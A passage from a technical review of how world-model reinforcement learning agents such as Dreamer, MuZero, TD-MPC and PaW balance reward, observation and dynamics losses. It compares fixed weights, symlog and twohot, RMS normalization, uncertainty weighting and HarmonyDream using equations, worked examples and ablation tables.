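Jiang presents these worst-case results as a guide to the assumptions that would rule them out. He cites work suggesting that the multi-step loss may be sound for linear systems with Gaussian noise, and notes that the tree-like model above would no longer be a counterexample if the data had to cover the states that the learned model visits. A neural network is unlikely to wrongly predict a reward of 100 for one unseen sequence. Smaller errors of this kind could still matter, because a planner or an actor searches for actions with high predicted rewards and tends to find the overestimates.

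### Dreamer without the observation loss

Ma and colleagues tested the reward-only extreme by setting w_o = 0 in DreamerV2 on their Meta-world tasks. The agents performed worse, and their results varied widely between runs. Their Finding 3 is that rewards alone do not provide enough signal for sample-efficient model-based learning. Sparse rewards cannot fully explain the poor results, since the reward was above zero in every listed frame of the Lever Pull trajectory described earlier.

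A larger reward weight did not fix the reward-only model. Under Adam, when w_o is zero, raising w_r only weakens the dynamics loss relative to the reward loss. An extreme learned reward weight can also make the dynamics loss diverge.

Ma and colleagues also compared reward prediction in the offline setup they had used for the Lever Pull test. They trained two DreamerV2 agents with w_r = 100, one with the observation loss (w_o = 1) and one without it (w_o = 0). They gathered 20,000 test segments of 50 steps from the same distribution as the training data. Each model received 35 frames and predicted the rewards for the remaining 15. The mean squared error was 0.379 with the observation loss and 0.416 without it.

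The observation loss thus reduced the error in predicting rewards by about 9%, even though the two losses compete to shape the latent state. This is plausibly because a latent state that tracks the arm and the objects can help predict rewards on new trajectories, whereas one fitted to rewards alone may rely on coincidences in the training data. The difference is modest, though, and Ma and colleagues report one number per model, with no measure of variation between training runs. The online results are stronger evidence that the observation loss helps the agent.

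Reconstruction remained useful under visual distraction, at least when the reward loss had enough weight, even though it uses capacity on irrelevant detail in cluttered scenes. Ma and colleagues compared their balanced version of DreamerV2 with RePo, a variant that drops reconstruction and adjusts the weight of the dynamics loss during training. The balanced version learned faster on DMC Remastered and on control tasks with natural videos as backgrounds. RePo's learning curves on DMC Remastered resembled those of the balanced method with w_o = 0.

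### DreamerV3's gradient-stopping ablation

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the 2025 *Nature* version of the DreamerV3 paper, reports a related experiment on 14 varied tasks. The experiment uses stop-gradients to control which losses shape the latent state. In one condition, the reward and value heads still learn to predict from the latent state, but their gradients do not reach the encoder or the transition model. The other condition blocks the reconstruction gradients instead.

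Performance depended mainly on the reconstruction gradients, whereas most earlier reinforcement-learning algorithms rely on reward and value prediction to form their representations. The preprint by Hafner and colleagues also reports that the reward and value gradients further improved performance on some tasks.

At first sight, this conflicts with the large gains that Ma and colleagues obtained by raising w_r. If the reward gradient contributes so little, why would multiplying it by 100 help? The two experiments change the balance of the losses in different ways, which is easier to see when the results are arranged by the ratio of w_r to w_o on the shared parameters:

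| w_r / w_o | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | DreamerV3 with reward and value gradients stopped | worse than the full agent on some tasks |
| 1 | default weights | baseline |
| 10 or 100 | DreamerV2 on Meta-world | better than the default |
| infinite | DreamerV3 with reconstruction gradients stopped | much worse than the full agent |
| infinite | DreamerV2 with w_o = 0 | poor and highly variable |

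The results in the table are consistent with performance rising as the reward loss gains weight and falling again when the observation loss is removed. However, the rows come from different agents and tasks, and DreamerV3's ablation also removes value gradients, so the rows are not points on a single measured curve.

Domination would also explain why stopping the reward gradient has little effect. If that gradient barely shapes the shared parameters at the default weights, removing it should change little. In the toy case, raising w_r from 0 to 1 changes nothing, but setting w_r = 100 puts the reward factor in the latent state. An ablation measures only what a loss contributes at its current weight, and the loss may be able to contribute far more at a different weight.

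*Dreamer-CDP* reports a similar comparison on Crafter, where the score gives extra credit for rare achievements. DreamerV3 scored 3.2% without reconstruction, compared with a published 14.5% for the original. A variant that predicts image features instead of pixels scored 16.2%, or 12.7% with the reward head's gradients blocked. The reward gradient therefore seems useful alongside a richer signal but inadequate as a replacement for it.

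### What else trains an implicit model

MuZero has no observation loss, yet it performs well. In the Atari results that Hafner and colleagues collected at 200 million frames, its median score across 57 games was 693% of a human player's, compared with 830% for DreamerV3. If reward is such a limited signal, MuZero must be getting information from another source.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe its training targets. From each stored state, the model usually predicts five steps ahead, and at every step it learns a reward, a value and a policy. The value target is

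z_t = r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + … + γ^{n−1} r_{t+n} + γ^n v_{t+n}

where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 and v_{t+n} is the value that MuZero's tree search estimated n steps later. This spreads a rare reward over many training examples. In one of their tasks n is 50 and γ is 0.995, so a single reward of 1 adds between 0.78 and 1 to the value targets of the 50 preceding states, and the term v_{t+n} can carry its influence further back.

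The policy target is the proportion of visits that the search gave to each action. It provides several numbers at every step, including steps with no reward. But both targets ultimately depend on reward. Until the agent has found some, the search has no reliable basis for preferring one action to another.

Hamrick and colleagues also tested whether MuZero would benefit from an observation loss. They added a network that reconstructs future observations from the predicted latent states and retrained the agent in five environments. Two, the maze game Minipacman and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, use pixels. The other three are control tasks where the agent observes a short vector of physical quantities. The researchers tried the loss with full MuZero and with two reduced versions. One of these, called Learn, uses the search to compute training targets but never to choose actions.

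| Environment | Learn's score without reconstruction (random policy = 0, full MuZero = 100) | Effect of adding reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Minipacman | 67.6 | faster start, similar final scores |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | faster start, similar final scores |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | faster start, similar final scores |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | no faster start, similar final scores |
| Acrobot | −0.1 | faster start; Learn obtains reward for the first time |

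Acrobot, in which the agent must swing up and balance a double pendulum, has sparse rewards. Without reconstruction, the Learn variant of MuZero did no better on this task than a random policy. Hamrick and colleagues attribute this to an impoverished model whose errors compound as it predicts further ahead. Full MuZero learned the task without reconstruction, probably because choosing actions by search gave it better data.

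Elsewhere the observation loss mostly made learning faster. This is compatible with Finding 3 because that finding concerns sample efficiency, while Hamrick and colleagues measured final scores after long training runs of up to five million updates. With enough experience, a model trained only on rewards, values and policies can serve the agent almost as well as one that also reconstructs observations. The experiment provides less evidence about domination by pixels, since three of the five environments have no images and the other two have simple ones.

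Other implicit models add a training signal that does not depend on reward. According to *Dreamer-CDP*, TD-MPC2 (the successor to TD-MPC) and EfficientZero (a more data-efficient relative of MuZero) use a design similar to SimSiam, a method for learning image features without labels. As in TD-MPC, the model learns to predict the encoding of the next observation, so every step gives it a whole vector to predict, even when the reward is zero.

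This signal has a weakness that pixel targets do not share, because the encoder also determines what the model has to predict. Jiang explains that in a random environment, a high latent-prediction loss can mean either that the model is bad or that the encoder has kept an important quantity that is inherently unpredictable. The noise floor therefore depends on the encoder, and training can lower the loss by discarding whatever is hard to predict. The problem largely disappears when the latent dynamics are deterministic, and TD-MPC2 models them that way.

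Latent prediction appears to work very well on Atari with only 400,000 frames of experience. Hafner and colleagues list a mean score of 190% of human performance for EfficientZero and 125% for DreamerV3. They caution that EfficientZero also uses tree search, prioritized replay of past experience and early resets of the game, so the gap can't be attributed to its losses alone.

TD-MPC and its successor, TD-MPC2, have less favourable results when they learn from images. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, DreamerV3 matched TD-MPC2 on 20 control tasks with vector inputs and outperformed it when the same tasks used images. Ma and colleagues found that the original TD-MPC failed to learn a meaningful policy on some of their image-based tasks, which they attribute to the missing observation loss. However, these agents also differ from Dreamer in many other ways, including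 how they plan. R2-Dreamer and Dreamer-CDP are closer comparisons, and both roughly matched DreamerV3 on standard benchmarks. A reward-trained model may therefore need some detailed prediction target at every step, but that target does not have to be an image.

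## Fixed weights and rules that rescale losses

The designer of a world model that predicts images or another detailed target has to decide how much to weight the reward loss relative to the loss for predicting that target. The simplest method is to choose constant weights before training. Other designers keep the weights near 1 and use a fixed rule to rescale the losses to more comparable sizes.

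### Weights set by hand

Ma and colleagues cite Temporal Predictive Coding and DreamerPro as examples of agents without a decoder that use hand-set reward weights of 100 or 1,000. Temporal Predictive Coding makes its predictions in latent space instead of in pixels, while DreamerPro predicts the cluster that an observation belongs to and uses w_r = 1,000. Neither agent sums pixel errors, but both evidently still needed a stronger reward loss.

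Finding such a number takes a lot of computing time. Ma and colleagues needed about 24 hours for one run of 250,000 steps on Meta-world, and they averaged five runs for each learning curve. With five runs per value, comparing w_r = 1, 10 and 100 on a single task would take about 15 days on one graphics processor. Doubling w_r from 1 to 128 gives eight values, which would take about 40 days to test, or 120 days if each were combined with three values of w_d.

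Weights that work for one task may not work for the next. Lever Pull and Handle Pull Side needed different weights even though they share a benchmark and an image size. Larger images raise L_o, so a w_r that balances the two losses at 64 × 64 pixels has to quadruple at 128 × 128. The scale of the reward matters even more. If an environment gives a reward of 10 for a success instead of 1, the same relative error makes the squared error 100 times larger, and w_r = 1 has the effect that w_r = 100 had before. The balance can also shift during a run, because the image loss tends to fall as the model improves, whereas the reward loss can jump when the agent discovers a new source of reward.

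The effect of a weight of 1 depends on whether the code sums or averages the errors over all the values in an image. PyTorch's *DreamerV3ModelLoss*, a ready-made version of the objective, gives the reconstruction, reward and dynamics losses a weight of 1 each and sums the errors. Changing one option makes it average them instead, which in the running example would make the reward loss larger than the reconstruction loss.

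### Symlog and twohot

DreamerV3's single configuration had to work on more than 150 tasks, which ruled out a search on each one. Hafner and colleagues kept the image and reward weights at 1 and changed the formulas of the losses. One of their tools is a function that compresses large numbers:

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

The network predicts symlog(y) instead of y, and the inverse function, symexp, converts the prediction back. Symlog hardly changes small numbers (0.1 becomes 0.095) but shrinks larger ones, so 1 becomes 0.69 and 1,000 becomes 6.9. If a network predicts zero for targets of 1 and 1,000, its squared errors differ by a factor of a million without symlog and by a factor of about 99 with it.

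DreamerV3 applies symlog to vector observations, such as a robot's joint angles and speeds, where one sensor's values may be thousands of times larger than another's. This reduces the imbalance between sensors and between environments, but it doesn't change the number of terms in a loss. Pixel values already lie in a narrow range. Applying symlog to pixels scaled from 0 to 1 shrinks small errors by at most half and L_o by at most a factor of four, and an image still contributes 12,288 terms.

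Squared error in symlog space also handles random rewards badly. Suppose pulling a lever gives a reward of 1,000 half the time and 0 otherwise. Symlog transforms these rewards to about 6.9 and 0, so the best single prediction is their average, about 3.45. Symexp converts this back to about 31, although the average reward is 500. DreamerV3 therefore predicts rewards with a classification loss that Hafner and colleagues call twohot.

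The reward head assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of reward values, or bins, whose spacing grows exponentially away from zero. PyTorch's version has 255 of them. The predicted reward is the average of the bin values, weighted by the probabilities. The training target puts all its weight on the two bins on either side of the true reward, in proportions that average to that reward. If neighbouring bins stood at 1 and 1.5, a reward of 1.2 would give them weights of 0.6 and 0.4. With t_k for the target weight of bin k and p_k for its predicted probability, the loss is

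L_r = −Σ t_k ln p_k

and its gradient with respect to the head's raw output for bin k is p_k − t_k. The bin values do not appear in the gradient, so a reward of 1,000 has no more influence than a reward of 1. With squared error and a prediction of zero, it would have 1,000 times as much. The head can also represent the random lever correctly, by putting half the probability at zero and half around 1,000.

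Twohot thus makes the reward gradient independent of the reward's units, but that gradient is still small compared with an image's. The vector of differences p_k − t_k has a length of at most √2, or about 1.4. In the running example, the image errors form a vector of length 5, so the gradient of L_o at the decoder's output has length 10. Even a completely wrong reward prediction produces an output gradient only about a seventh as long, before backpropagation rescales both. This is consistent with the hundredfold gap between DreamerV3's losses on RLBench. Ma and colleagues attribute that gap mainly to the number of values in an image, which neither symlog nor twohot changes.

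The value of the twohot loss can also be misleading. If the model starts by assigning equal probability to 255 bins, the loss starts at ln 255, or about 5.5. When the true reward lies halfway between two bins, even a perfect prediction has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A designer comparing loss curves could mistake this remainder for error that more training could reduce.

### KL balancing and free bits

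Two further rules in DreamerV3 concern the dynamics loss L_d, the divergence between the encoder's distribution q and the transition model's prediction p. Training can lower it by improving the prediction or by stripping information from the encoding. To limit the second effect, Hafner and colleagues split L_d into two terms, using a stop-gradient, sg:

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

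L_dyn and L_rep have the same value but different gradients. L_dyn, with a weight of 1, moves the prediction towards the encoding, while L_rep, with a weight of 0.1, moves the encoding towards the prediction. This technique, called KL balancing, makes the transition model adapt more than the encoder.

The max in each formula implements free bits. While the divergence is below 1 nat, about 1.44 bits, the term is constant and has no gradient, so the model trains only on its predictions of images, rewards and episode endings. The encoder can therefore record a small amount of unpredictable information at every step without penalty. For example, recording whether a gripper has caught a lever takes ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats if both outcomes are equally likely, which is below the 1-nat threshold.

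Earlier world models needed a different weight on the representation loss for each kind of scene. According to Hafner and colleagues, complex 3D environments needed a large weight to remove irrelevant detail, while games with static backgrounds needed a small one because single pixels might matter. They found that combining a small weight with free bits worked for both.

These rules prevent the dynamics loss from removing all information from the latent state, but they don't affect the ratio of the observation loss L_o to the reward loss L_r. The free nat can encode a random flicker in the background as easily as the state of the gripper. With equal weights on L_o and L_r, the encoder will probably record the flicker or the gripper, whichever changes more pixels. The clipped terms also contribute no gradient, but they add 1.1, or 11 times the reward loss in the running example, to the reported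 total.

DreamerV3 also limits spikes in the dynamics loss. It mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into both q and p, so no probability can come too close to zero. For a variable with 32 possible values, the divergence cannot exceed about 8 nats.

Implementations of DreamerV3's loss use different constants. By default, PyTorch uses an older form of KL balancing with a factor of 0.8, which weights the two terms 4 to 1 instead of 10 to 1, and omits the uniform mixture. Its documentation also describes free bits as a minimum for each categorical variable, whereas the formula in the DreamerV3 paper clips the whole divergence. For a latent state with 32 such variables, the allowance would be 32 nats instead of 1. Two agents said to use DreamerV3's loss may therefore treat unpredictable information quite differently.

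### Dividing each loss by its running size

Dreamer 4 does adjust the overall size of each loss. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, train a single transformer network with several kinds of input and output, and they divide every loss term by a running estimate of its root-mean-square (RMS). The usual way to keep such an estimate is to update an average s of the squared loss after each batch:

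s ← β s + (1 − β) L²

The program then divides L by √s, which it treats as a constant when computing the gradient. The decay rate β, a number slightly below 1, determines how long old batches affect the average.

If the losses in the running example hold steady, and L_d is 3, the calculation is simple:

| Loss | Value | Effective weight, 1/√s | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_o | 25 | 0.04 | 1 |
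| L_r | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| L_d | 3 | 0.33 | 1 |

Near this steady state, a 1% reduction in any of the losses lowers the total by the same amount. Doubling the image's width and height quadruples both L_o and its RMS, so L_o still contributes 1 to the total. Changing the units of a squared-error reward loss, or averaging pixel errors instead of summing them, also scales the loss and its RMS equally and leaves the contribution unchanged.

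Losses that contribute equally can still have unequal gradients. The weights for L_r and L_o in the table differ by a factor of 250, the same factor that made the reward gradient 16 times too long in the earlier calculation, so the normalized losses may also need constant weights.

Dreamer 4 has at least one such constant. Its tokenizer, which compresses video frames for the dynamics model, trains on the squared pixel error plus 0.2 times LPIPS, a loss that compares images by the features a pretrained network extracts from them. After normalization, LPIPS contributes about a fifth as much as the pixel loss at any resolution.

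Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, reproduced Dreamer 4 with 350 million parameters and trained it on 200 simulated control tasks. They separately normalized the two tokenizer losses, the two branches of the video-prediction loss and the twohot reward loss. They say they did this to avoid retuning the weights whenever the dataset, resolution or network changes. They kept the LPIPS factor of 0.2, although their frames are 224 × 224 pixels and Dreamer 4's Minecraft frames are 360 × 640. Their reward head has 255 bins and covers symlog values from −10 to 10, which correspond to rewards from about −22,000 to 22,000. Neither paper gives the decay rate β, although Hansen and Wang's released training code has to set one.

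Neither paper compares training with and without the normalization, so the success of Dreamer 4 in Minecraft can't be credited to this rule specifically. In a related experiment, Hansen and Wang trained their pretrained model for another 30,000 steps, once with a reward loss whose gradients reached the dynamics model and once without any reward loss. Across the 200 tasks, the predicted video scored 3.14 decibels above a baseline that repeats the last frame when the model was trained with the reward loss, and 3.01 decibels above it without. They did not consider this difference significant, so the normalized reward loss did not noticeably damage video prediction. The experiment did not test whether the reward loss made the model more useful for choosing actions.

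### Losses near zero and losses at their noise floor

The most direct way to equalize losses is to weight each by the reciprocal of its value on the current batch. Ma and colleagues advise against this because the weights respond to every outlier and a very small loss gets a very large weight. They learn the weights during training instead. Dividing each loss by its running RMS reduces the effect of outliers by averaging over many batches.

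Dividing by the RMS also amplifies rare losses less than dividing by a running mean would. Suppose the reward loss is 10 in one batch out of 100 and zero in the rest. Its mean is 0.1 and its RMS is 1. Dividing by the mean would raise the loss in the rare batch to 100, while dividing by the RMS leaves it at 10. With the RMS, however, the loss contributes only 0.1 on average, a tenth of what a steady loss contributes. Dreamer 4 compensates for rare rewards by filling half of the agent's training mixture with sequences that accomplish one of the tasks.

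A loss that has settled near zero causes more trouble. Suppose the model predicts rewards almost perfectly, with L_r = 0.001 and an effective weight of 1,000. The agent then finds a new kind of reward that produces a loss of 5. If the program divides by the old estimate, that batch contributes 5,000. If it updates the estimate first, the contribution can't exceed 1/√(1 − β), which is 10 for β = 0.99 and about 32 for β = 0.999.

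The spike also affects later batches. With β = 0.99, it raises √s from 0.001 to 0.5, so a loss that returns to 0.001 contributes only 0.002. √s then takes about 460 batches to shrink tenfold. A larger β lets the rescaled loss jump higher and prolongs the recovery, while a smaller one makes the weights noisier. The missing decay rate therefore matters to anyone reproducing the method.

A lower limit on the denominator would help. DreamerV3 uses one when it normalizes returns, the total rewards that its actor learns to maximize. Hafner and colleagues warn that when rewards are sparse, the spread of returns can be close to zero, and dividing by it then greatly amplifies the returns regardless of their size. They therefore divide by the spread only when it exceeds 1. A lower limit would also work for losses, but the designer would have to choose one for each loss, and the choice would again depend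 on the loss's units.

Noise floors cause the opposite problem, because normalization holds a loss's contribution at 1 even after the model has learned all it can from it. Suppose L_o is 25, of which 24.5 is camera noise. After division by the RMS it contributes 1, but further learning can remove only 0.02 of that, compared with all of the 1 contributed by a noise-free reward loss. The rule therefore gives too little weight to what remains to be learned about the image. If instead the reward loss has a noise floor of 0.1, its effective weight stays at 10 indefinitely. The random part of the reward gradient is then ten times larger than at w_r = 1, and under Adam that noise shortens the steps on the shared parameters.

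Constants that were harmless with fixed weights matter here as well. The full Gaussian log-probability adds about 11,300 to L_o without changing its gradient. Computing the RMS from this larger value reduces the effective weight of the observation loss by a factor of about 450. The unavoidable part of the twohot loss has a similar but smaller effect on the reward weight.

For Dreamer 4's video loss, Hafner and colleagues address part of the noise problem with a fixed weight. The model learns to recover clean frame representations from corrupted ones, with a signal level τ that runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for clean data. At low signal levels there is little to learn, because the best the model can do is predict an average. They multiply the loss by

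w(τ) = 0.9τ + 0.1

so that pure noise counts a tenth as much as clean data. They tested this rule in a series of cumulative changes to the model. Adding it lowered the Fréchet video distance, a measure of how far generated videos differ statistically from real ones, from 151 to 102. That is direct evidence for giving less weight to examples whose errors are mostly irreducible, although the test concerned video quality and not the balance with rewards.

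### A weight that falls as returns rise

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces PaW, a method that sets a loss weight according to how well the agent is doing, whereas the rules so far depend on the losses or on the noise in their targets. PaW uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to act in text environments, and also trains the same model to predict the text that the environment returns after each action. The two tasks share the whole network. The policy loss, which makes successful actions more likely, competes with the observation loss, which trains the text predictions. There is no separate loss for predicting rewards.

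Every observation contains many words to predict, while the reward may be one number at the end of an episode. Lu and colleagues were concerned that a large fixed weight would let the observation loss dominate. They have the agent attempt each task several times, eight in the household and shopping environments, and give the observation loss for that group of attempts a weight of

λ = max(0, 1 − R̄ / R_max)

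where R̄ is the group's mean return and R_max the highest return possible. If only success pays, λ is 0.75 when two of the eight attempts succeed, 0.125 when seven do and zero when all do. The agent therefore learns most about its environment on tasks it usually fails.

The ablation used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO, with results averaged over three random seeds:

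| Training method | Success in ALFWorld (household tasks) | Success in WebShop (online shopping) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| PaW with λ fixed at 1 | 75.5% | 67.0% |
| PaW with λ set by the return | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| PaW with λ set by the return, but cross-entropy as the observation loss | 68.5% | 57.2% |

Most of the improvement came from adding the observation loss at all. The return-dependent weight added 2.4 percentage points in ALFWorld and 1.6 in WebShop, which are small differences for three seeds. The ablation also doesn't show whether this gain came from adapting the weight or simply from lowering it. Once the agent succeeds on three quarters of its attempts, the average λ is about 0.25, much smaller than the weight of 1 in the fixed version. A constant of 0.3 or 0.5 might have done just as well, but the ablation did not include one.

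The form of the observation loss made a larger difference. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting text, has a gradient of size 1 − p on the raw score of the correct token (a word or word fragment), where p is the probability the model gave that token. For unpredictable text such as product codes and random strings, p is close to zero, so the gradient is close to its maximum. PaW instead uses the loss 1 − p, whose gradient has size p(1 − p), which is 100 times smaller at p = 0.01. PaW also ignores any token that the model already gives a probability above 0.2.

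Lu and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy overfits the noisy parts of observations. That is plausible, but their loss also shrinks the observation gradient overall, since the gradient for a single word cannot exceed 0.16. The cross-entropy version may have done worse than GRPO alone partly because its observation loss was too large at the same λ. Running cross-entropy with a much smaller weight would distinguish the two explanations.

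The rule seems most useful when the agent almost never succeeds. In WebShop, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached a success rate of 4.0% with GRPO alone and 62.2% with PaW. GRPO compares each attempt with the average of its group, so the policy learns nothing from a group of identical failures. In such a group λ is 1, and the observation loss still trains the network.

Applying the same rule to a Dreamer-type agent would be riskier. A language agent trained with PaW does not use its predictions of observations when it acts, so it can stop training them once it succeeds. Dreamer's actor learns inside the world model, and DreamerV2 learned poorly on Meta-world without an observation loss. The rule also requires a known maximum return and does not adjust for the sizes of the losses. Summing the observation loss over words instead of averaging it would make the observation gradient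 grow with the length of the text, but λ would stay the same.

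## Weights learned during training: uncertainty weighting and HarmonyDream

A designer can also make each loss weight a trainable parameter and let gradient descent adjust it along with the network. If the training objective is only the sum w_o L_o + w_r L_r, however, the optimizer can lower it by shrinking both weights towards zero, and the model then learns nothing. The objective therefore needs a second term that grows as the weights shrink, and the size of that term determines how much each loss contributes.

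### Uncertainty weighting

Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, derived such a term from probability theory. They treat the network's output f as the mean of a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. Each task has its own σ, which is the same for every input. The negative log-probability of the true value y is then

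(y − f)² / (2σ²) + log σ + ½ log 2π

The last term is a constant. The first term is the squared error weighted by 1/(2σ²), so a task with a large σ gets a small weight.

The log σ term stops the optimizer from raising σ forever. Suppose the squared error is 0.1. Leaving out the constant, the expression equals 2.70 at σ = 0.1, −0.65 at σ = 0.32 and 2.30 at σ = 10. Without the log term, its value at σ = 10 would be 0.0005, and a still larger σ would always be better. To find the best σ, set the derivative to zero:

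−(y − f)²/σ³ + 1/σ = 0

Averaged over the data, this makes σ² equal to the mean squared error. The weighted error is then ½, whatever the size of the original error. As the model improves, σ shrinks and the weight grows.

In practice, the network learns s = log σ² instead of σ, which keeps the variance positive and avoids division by zero. For classification, Kendall and colleagues divide the network's raw outputs by σ² before converting them to probabilities. The resulting loss is approximately L/σ² + log σ, with equality only at σ = 1.

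They tested the method on images of city streets, training one network to label each pixel's category, estimate depth and separate individual objects. By the end of training, the learned weights for category labels, depth and object separation were in the ratio 43 : 1 : 0.16. A grid search wide enough to cover that range would have needed many runs.

### Why uncertainty weighting makes the image dominate more

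A world model has one reward to predict at each step but 12,288 pixel values. If all the pixels share one standard deviation σ_o, their log-probabilities add up to a single squared-error sum and 12,288 copies of the log term:

L_o/(2σ_o²) + 12,288 log σ_o + L_r/(2σ_r²) + log σ_r

The best σ_o² is therefore L_o/12,288, the mean squared error per pixel value, while the best σ_r² is simply L_r. In the running example, where L_o is 24.6 before rounding, the result is:

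| Loss | Value | Best σ² | Weight, 1/(2σ²) | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_o | 24.6 | 0.002 | 250 | 6,144 |
| L_r | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |

With D values in the image, the image term is always D/2 and the reward term always ½. Uncertainty weighting therefore raises the ratio between the weighted losses from 250 to 1 with equal weights to 12,288 to 1. At 128 × 128 pixels, the ratio would be 49,152 to 1. Under Adam, the 12,288 to 1 ratio has the same effect as keeping w_o at 1 and cutting w_r to 0.02. Uncertainty weighting would lower the ratio only if L_r were already below 0.002.

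Substituting the best values of σ back into the objective gives, up to a constant,

6,144 log L_o + ½ log L_r

By this measure, reducing the pixel loss by 0.01% is worth as much as reducing the reward loss by 71%. The reward loss therefore does almost nothing to make a model trained this way represent a small lever.

The statistics behind this result would be sound if every pixel carried independent noise, because an image would then supply 12,288 measurements and the reward only one. But reconstruction errors are correlated, because when the model puts the robot's arm in the wrong place, hundreds of neighbouring pixels are wrong together. The formula counts each one as separate evidence. It also cannot account for the agent needing accurate rewards more than accurate pixels. Ma and colleagues similarly object that uncertainty weighting treats each pixel as equal to the reward and ignores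 the difference in dimension between image and reward.

Kendall and colleagues did not have this problem, because they averaged each loss over the labelled pixels and added one log term per task. Averaging divides the image's total log-probability by the number of pixels, so the image counts as one measurement. LibMTL, a multi-task learning library, also adds one log term per loss. With its uncertainty-weighting code, L_o and L_r would each contribute ½ at the optimum, even if the pixel errors were summed. The 12,288-to-1 ratio therefore comes from following the Gaussian derivation literally, as Ma and colleagues did when they implemented the method for comparison.

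### Noise, neglect and slow weights

Later objections apply even when the log terms are counted per task. *Investigating Uncertainty Weighting for Multi-Task Learning* (Kirchdorfer, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) points out that many losses, such as those based on cosine similarity, are not the log-probability of any natural noise model. The dynamics loss L_d in a world model has the same problem because it compares two distributions and has no noisy target whose σ could be estimated. The classification version of uncertainty weighting is also doubtful for the small reward losses of a trained model. A classification loss of 0.1 gives σ = 0.45, far from the value of 1 where the approximation is exact.

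A more serious objection for world models is that σ measures the model's total error, whatever its source. Kirchdorfer and colleagues trained small networks on a straight line with added noise of known size. When there was little data or the network was small, the learned σ differed considerably from the true noise level because it also included error that more data or a larger network would have removed.

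Uncertainty weighting could therefore treat a neglected reward like a noisy one. In the earlier example, where the latent state omits the gripper's hold on the lever, the squared reward error on pulls was about 10. Uncertainty weighting would set the reward weight to 0.05, just as it would if the rewards were random. But the error comes from information missing from the latent state, and a larger reward weight might have put that information there.

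Learned loss weights can also be slow to adapt. Kirchdorfer and colleagues trained the same network twice on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes, once with the usual starting values for the loss weights and once with the final values from an earlier run. The two sets of weights took about 100 of the 400 training epochs to reach similar values. Kendall and colleagues had found that their weights converged within a few hundred updates from different starting values.

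The optimizers may explain the difference. Kendall and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent, which takes a large step when σ is badly wrong. Kirchdorfer and colleagues used Adam, which moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each update, however wrong the parameter is. Their 636 training images, in batches of two, give 318 updates per epoch, or about 32,000 in 100 epochs. At a learning rate of 0.0001, one of the values they searched, that many updates can change a weight by a factor of about 24.

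Kirchdorfer and colleagues also found that uncertainty weighting tends to overfit. As the training loss falls, σ shrinks and the weight rises without limit, so the tasks the network has already fitted best get the most weight. They suspect that the log term is too weak to prevent this. A Dreamer-type agent is probably vulnerable to this overfitting early in training, when its replay buffer is small and the network can memorize the few rewards in it.

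### Closed-form weights

Since the best σ has a simple formula, a program can calculate it instead of learning it. For a loss based on absolute errors, the best σ equals the loss, so the weight is 1/L. Kirchdorfer and colleagues use this weight for every loss, with a stop-gradient so that training treats the weight as a constant. The weights adjust immediately to each batch. Elich and colleagues show that multiplying one loss by any constant does not affect the resulting objective, because the weight is divided by the same constant.

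In a world model, however, responding immediately could be harmful when rewards are rare. Suppose the reward loss is 0.0001 in 99 batches and 10 in the hundredth, where the agent finds something new. Weighting each batch by 1/L multiplies the uninformative batches by 10,000 and the informative one by 0.1. Because the gradient of a squared error grows with the square root of the loss, the informative batch's gradient would then be about 300 times smaller than the others. A slowly learned σ instead settles near the average loss of 0.1 and gives every batch a weight of 10, so the informative batch's gradient stays about 300 times larger than the others.

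Kirchdorfer and colleagues go on to replace the inverse losses with a softmax, which makes the weights positive and forces them to add up to 1:

w_k = exp(1/(L_k T)) / Σ_j exp(1/(L_j T))

The temperature T controls how evenly the weights are spread. This version beat learned uncertainty weighting in all the paper's image experiments, but its exponentials seem poorly suited to losses as unequal as those of a world model. In the running example, the reward loss gets 21,000 times the weight of the observation loss at T = 1 and only 1.6 times its weight at T = 20. At T = 2 the factor is about 150, which seems reasonable, but if the reward loss then halves to 0.05, the factor jumps to more than 21,000. No weight can exceed 1, but this limit does little to prevent domination, because under Adam the ratio between the weights matters more than their size.

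The temperature T also needs tuning. Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues first described the method in *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning* (2024), where they tried four networks on street scenes and found that the best temperatures were between 20 and 48. The 2026 paper considers learning T by gradient descent, but this brings back the original problem of learnable weights, because T can shrink to zero and leave all the weight on the smallest loss. The paper therefore adds a penalty of 1/T.

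### HarmonyDream's loss

HarmonyDream, the method that Ma and colleagues developed after their experiments with fixed reward weights, keeps the learned σ but drops the Gaussian model. They treat the whole image as one task and the reward as another, and add one log term for each. The objective is

Σ_i (L_i/σ_i + log σ_i), for i = o, r, d

Setting the derivative of the expected value with respect to σ to zero gives

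−E[L]/σ² + 1/σ = 0

so the best σ is E[L], the average loss, and each weighted loss L/σ averages exactly 1. In the running example, the weights settle at 1/25 = 0.04 for the observation loss and 1/0.1 = 10 for the reward loss. The ratio of the weighted losses is 1 to 1, compared with 12,288 to 1 under the per-pixel likelihood. Since the formula requires no noise model, it applies to the dynamics loss as well.

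When σ is at its optimal value, the objective equals log E[L_o] + log E[L_r] + log E[L_d], plus a constant. It therefore balances the losses in the same way as Dreamer 4's normalization, but HarmonyDream uses gradient descent where Dreamer 4 uses a moving average with a manually chosen decay rate.

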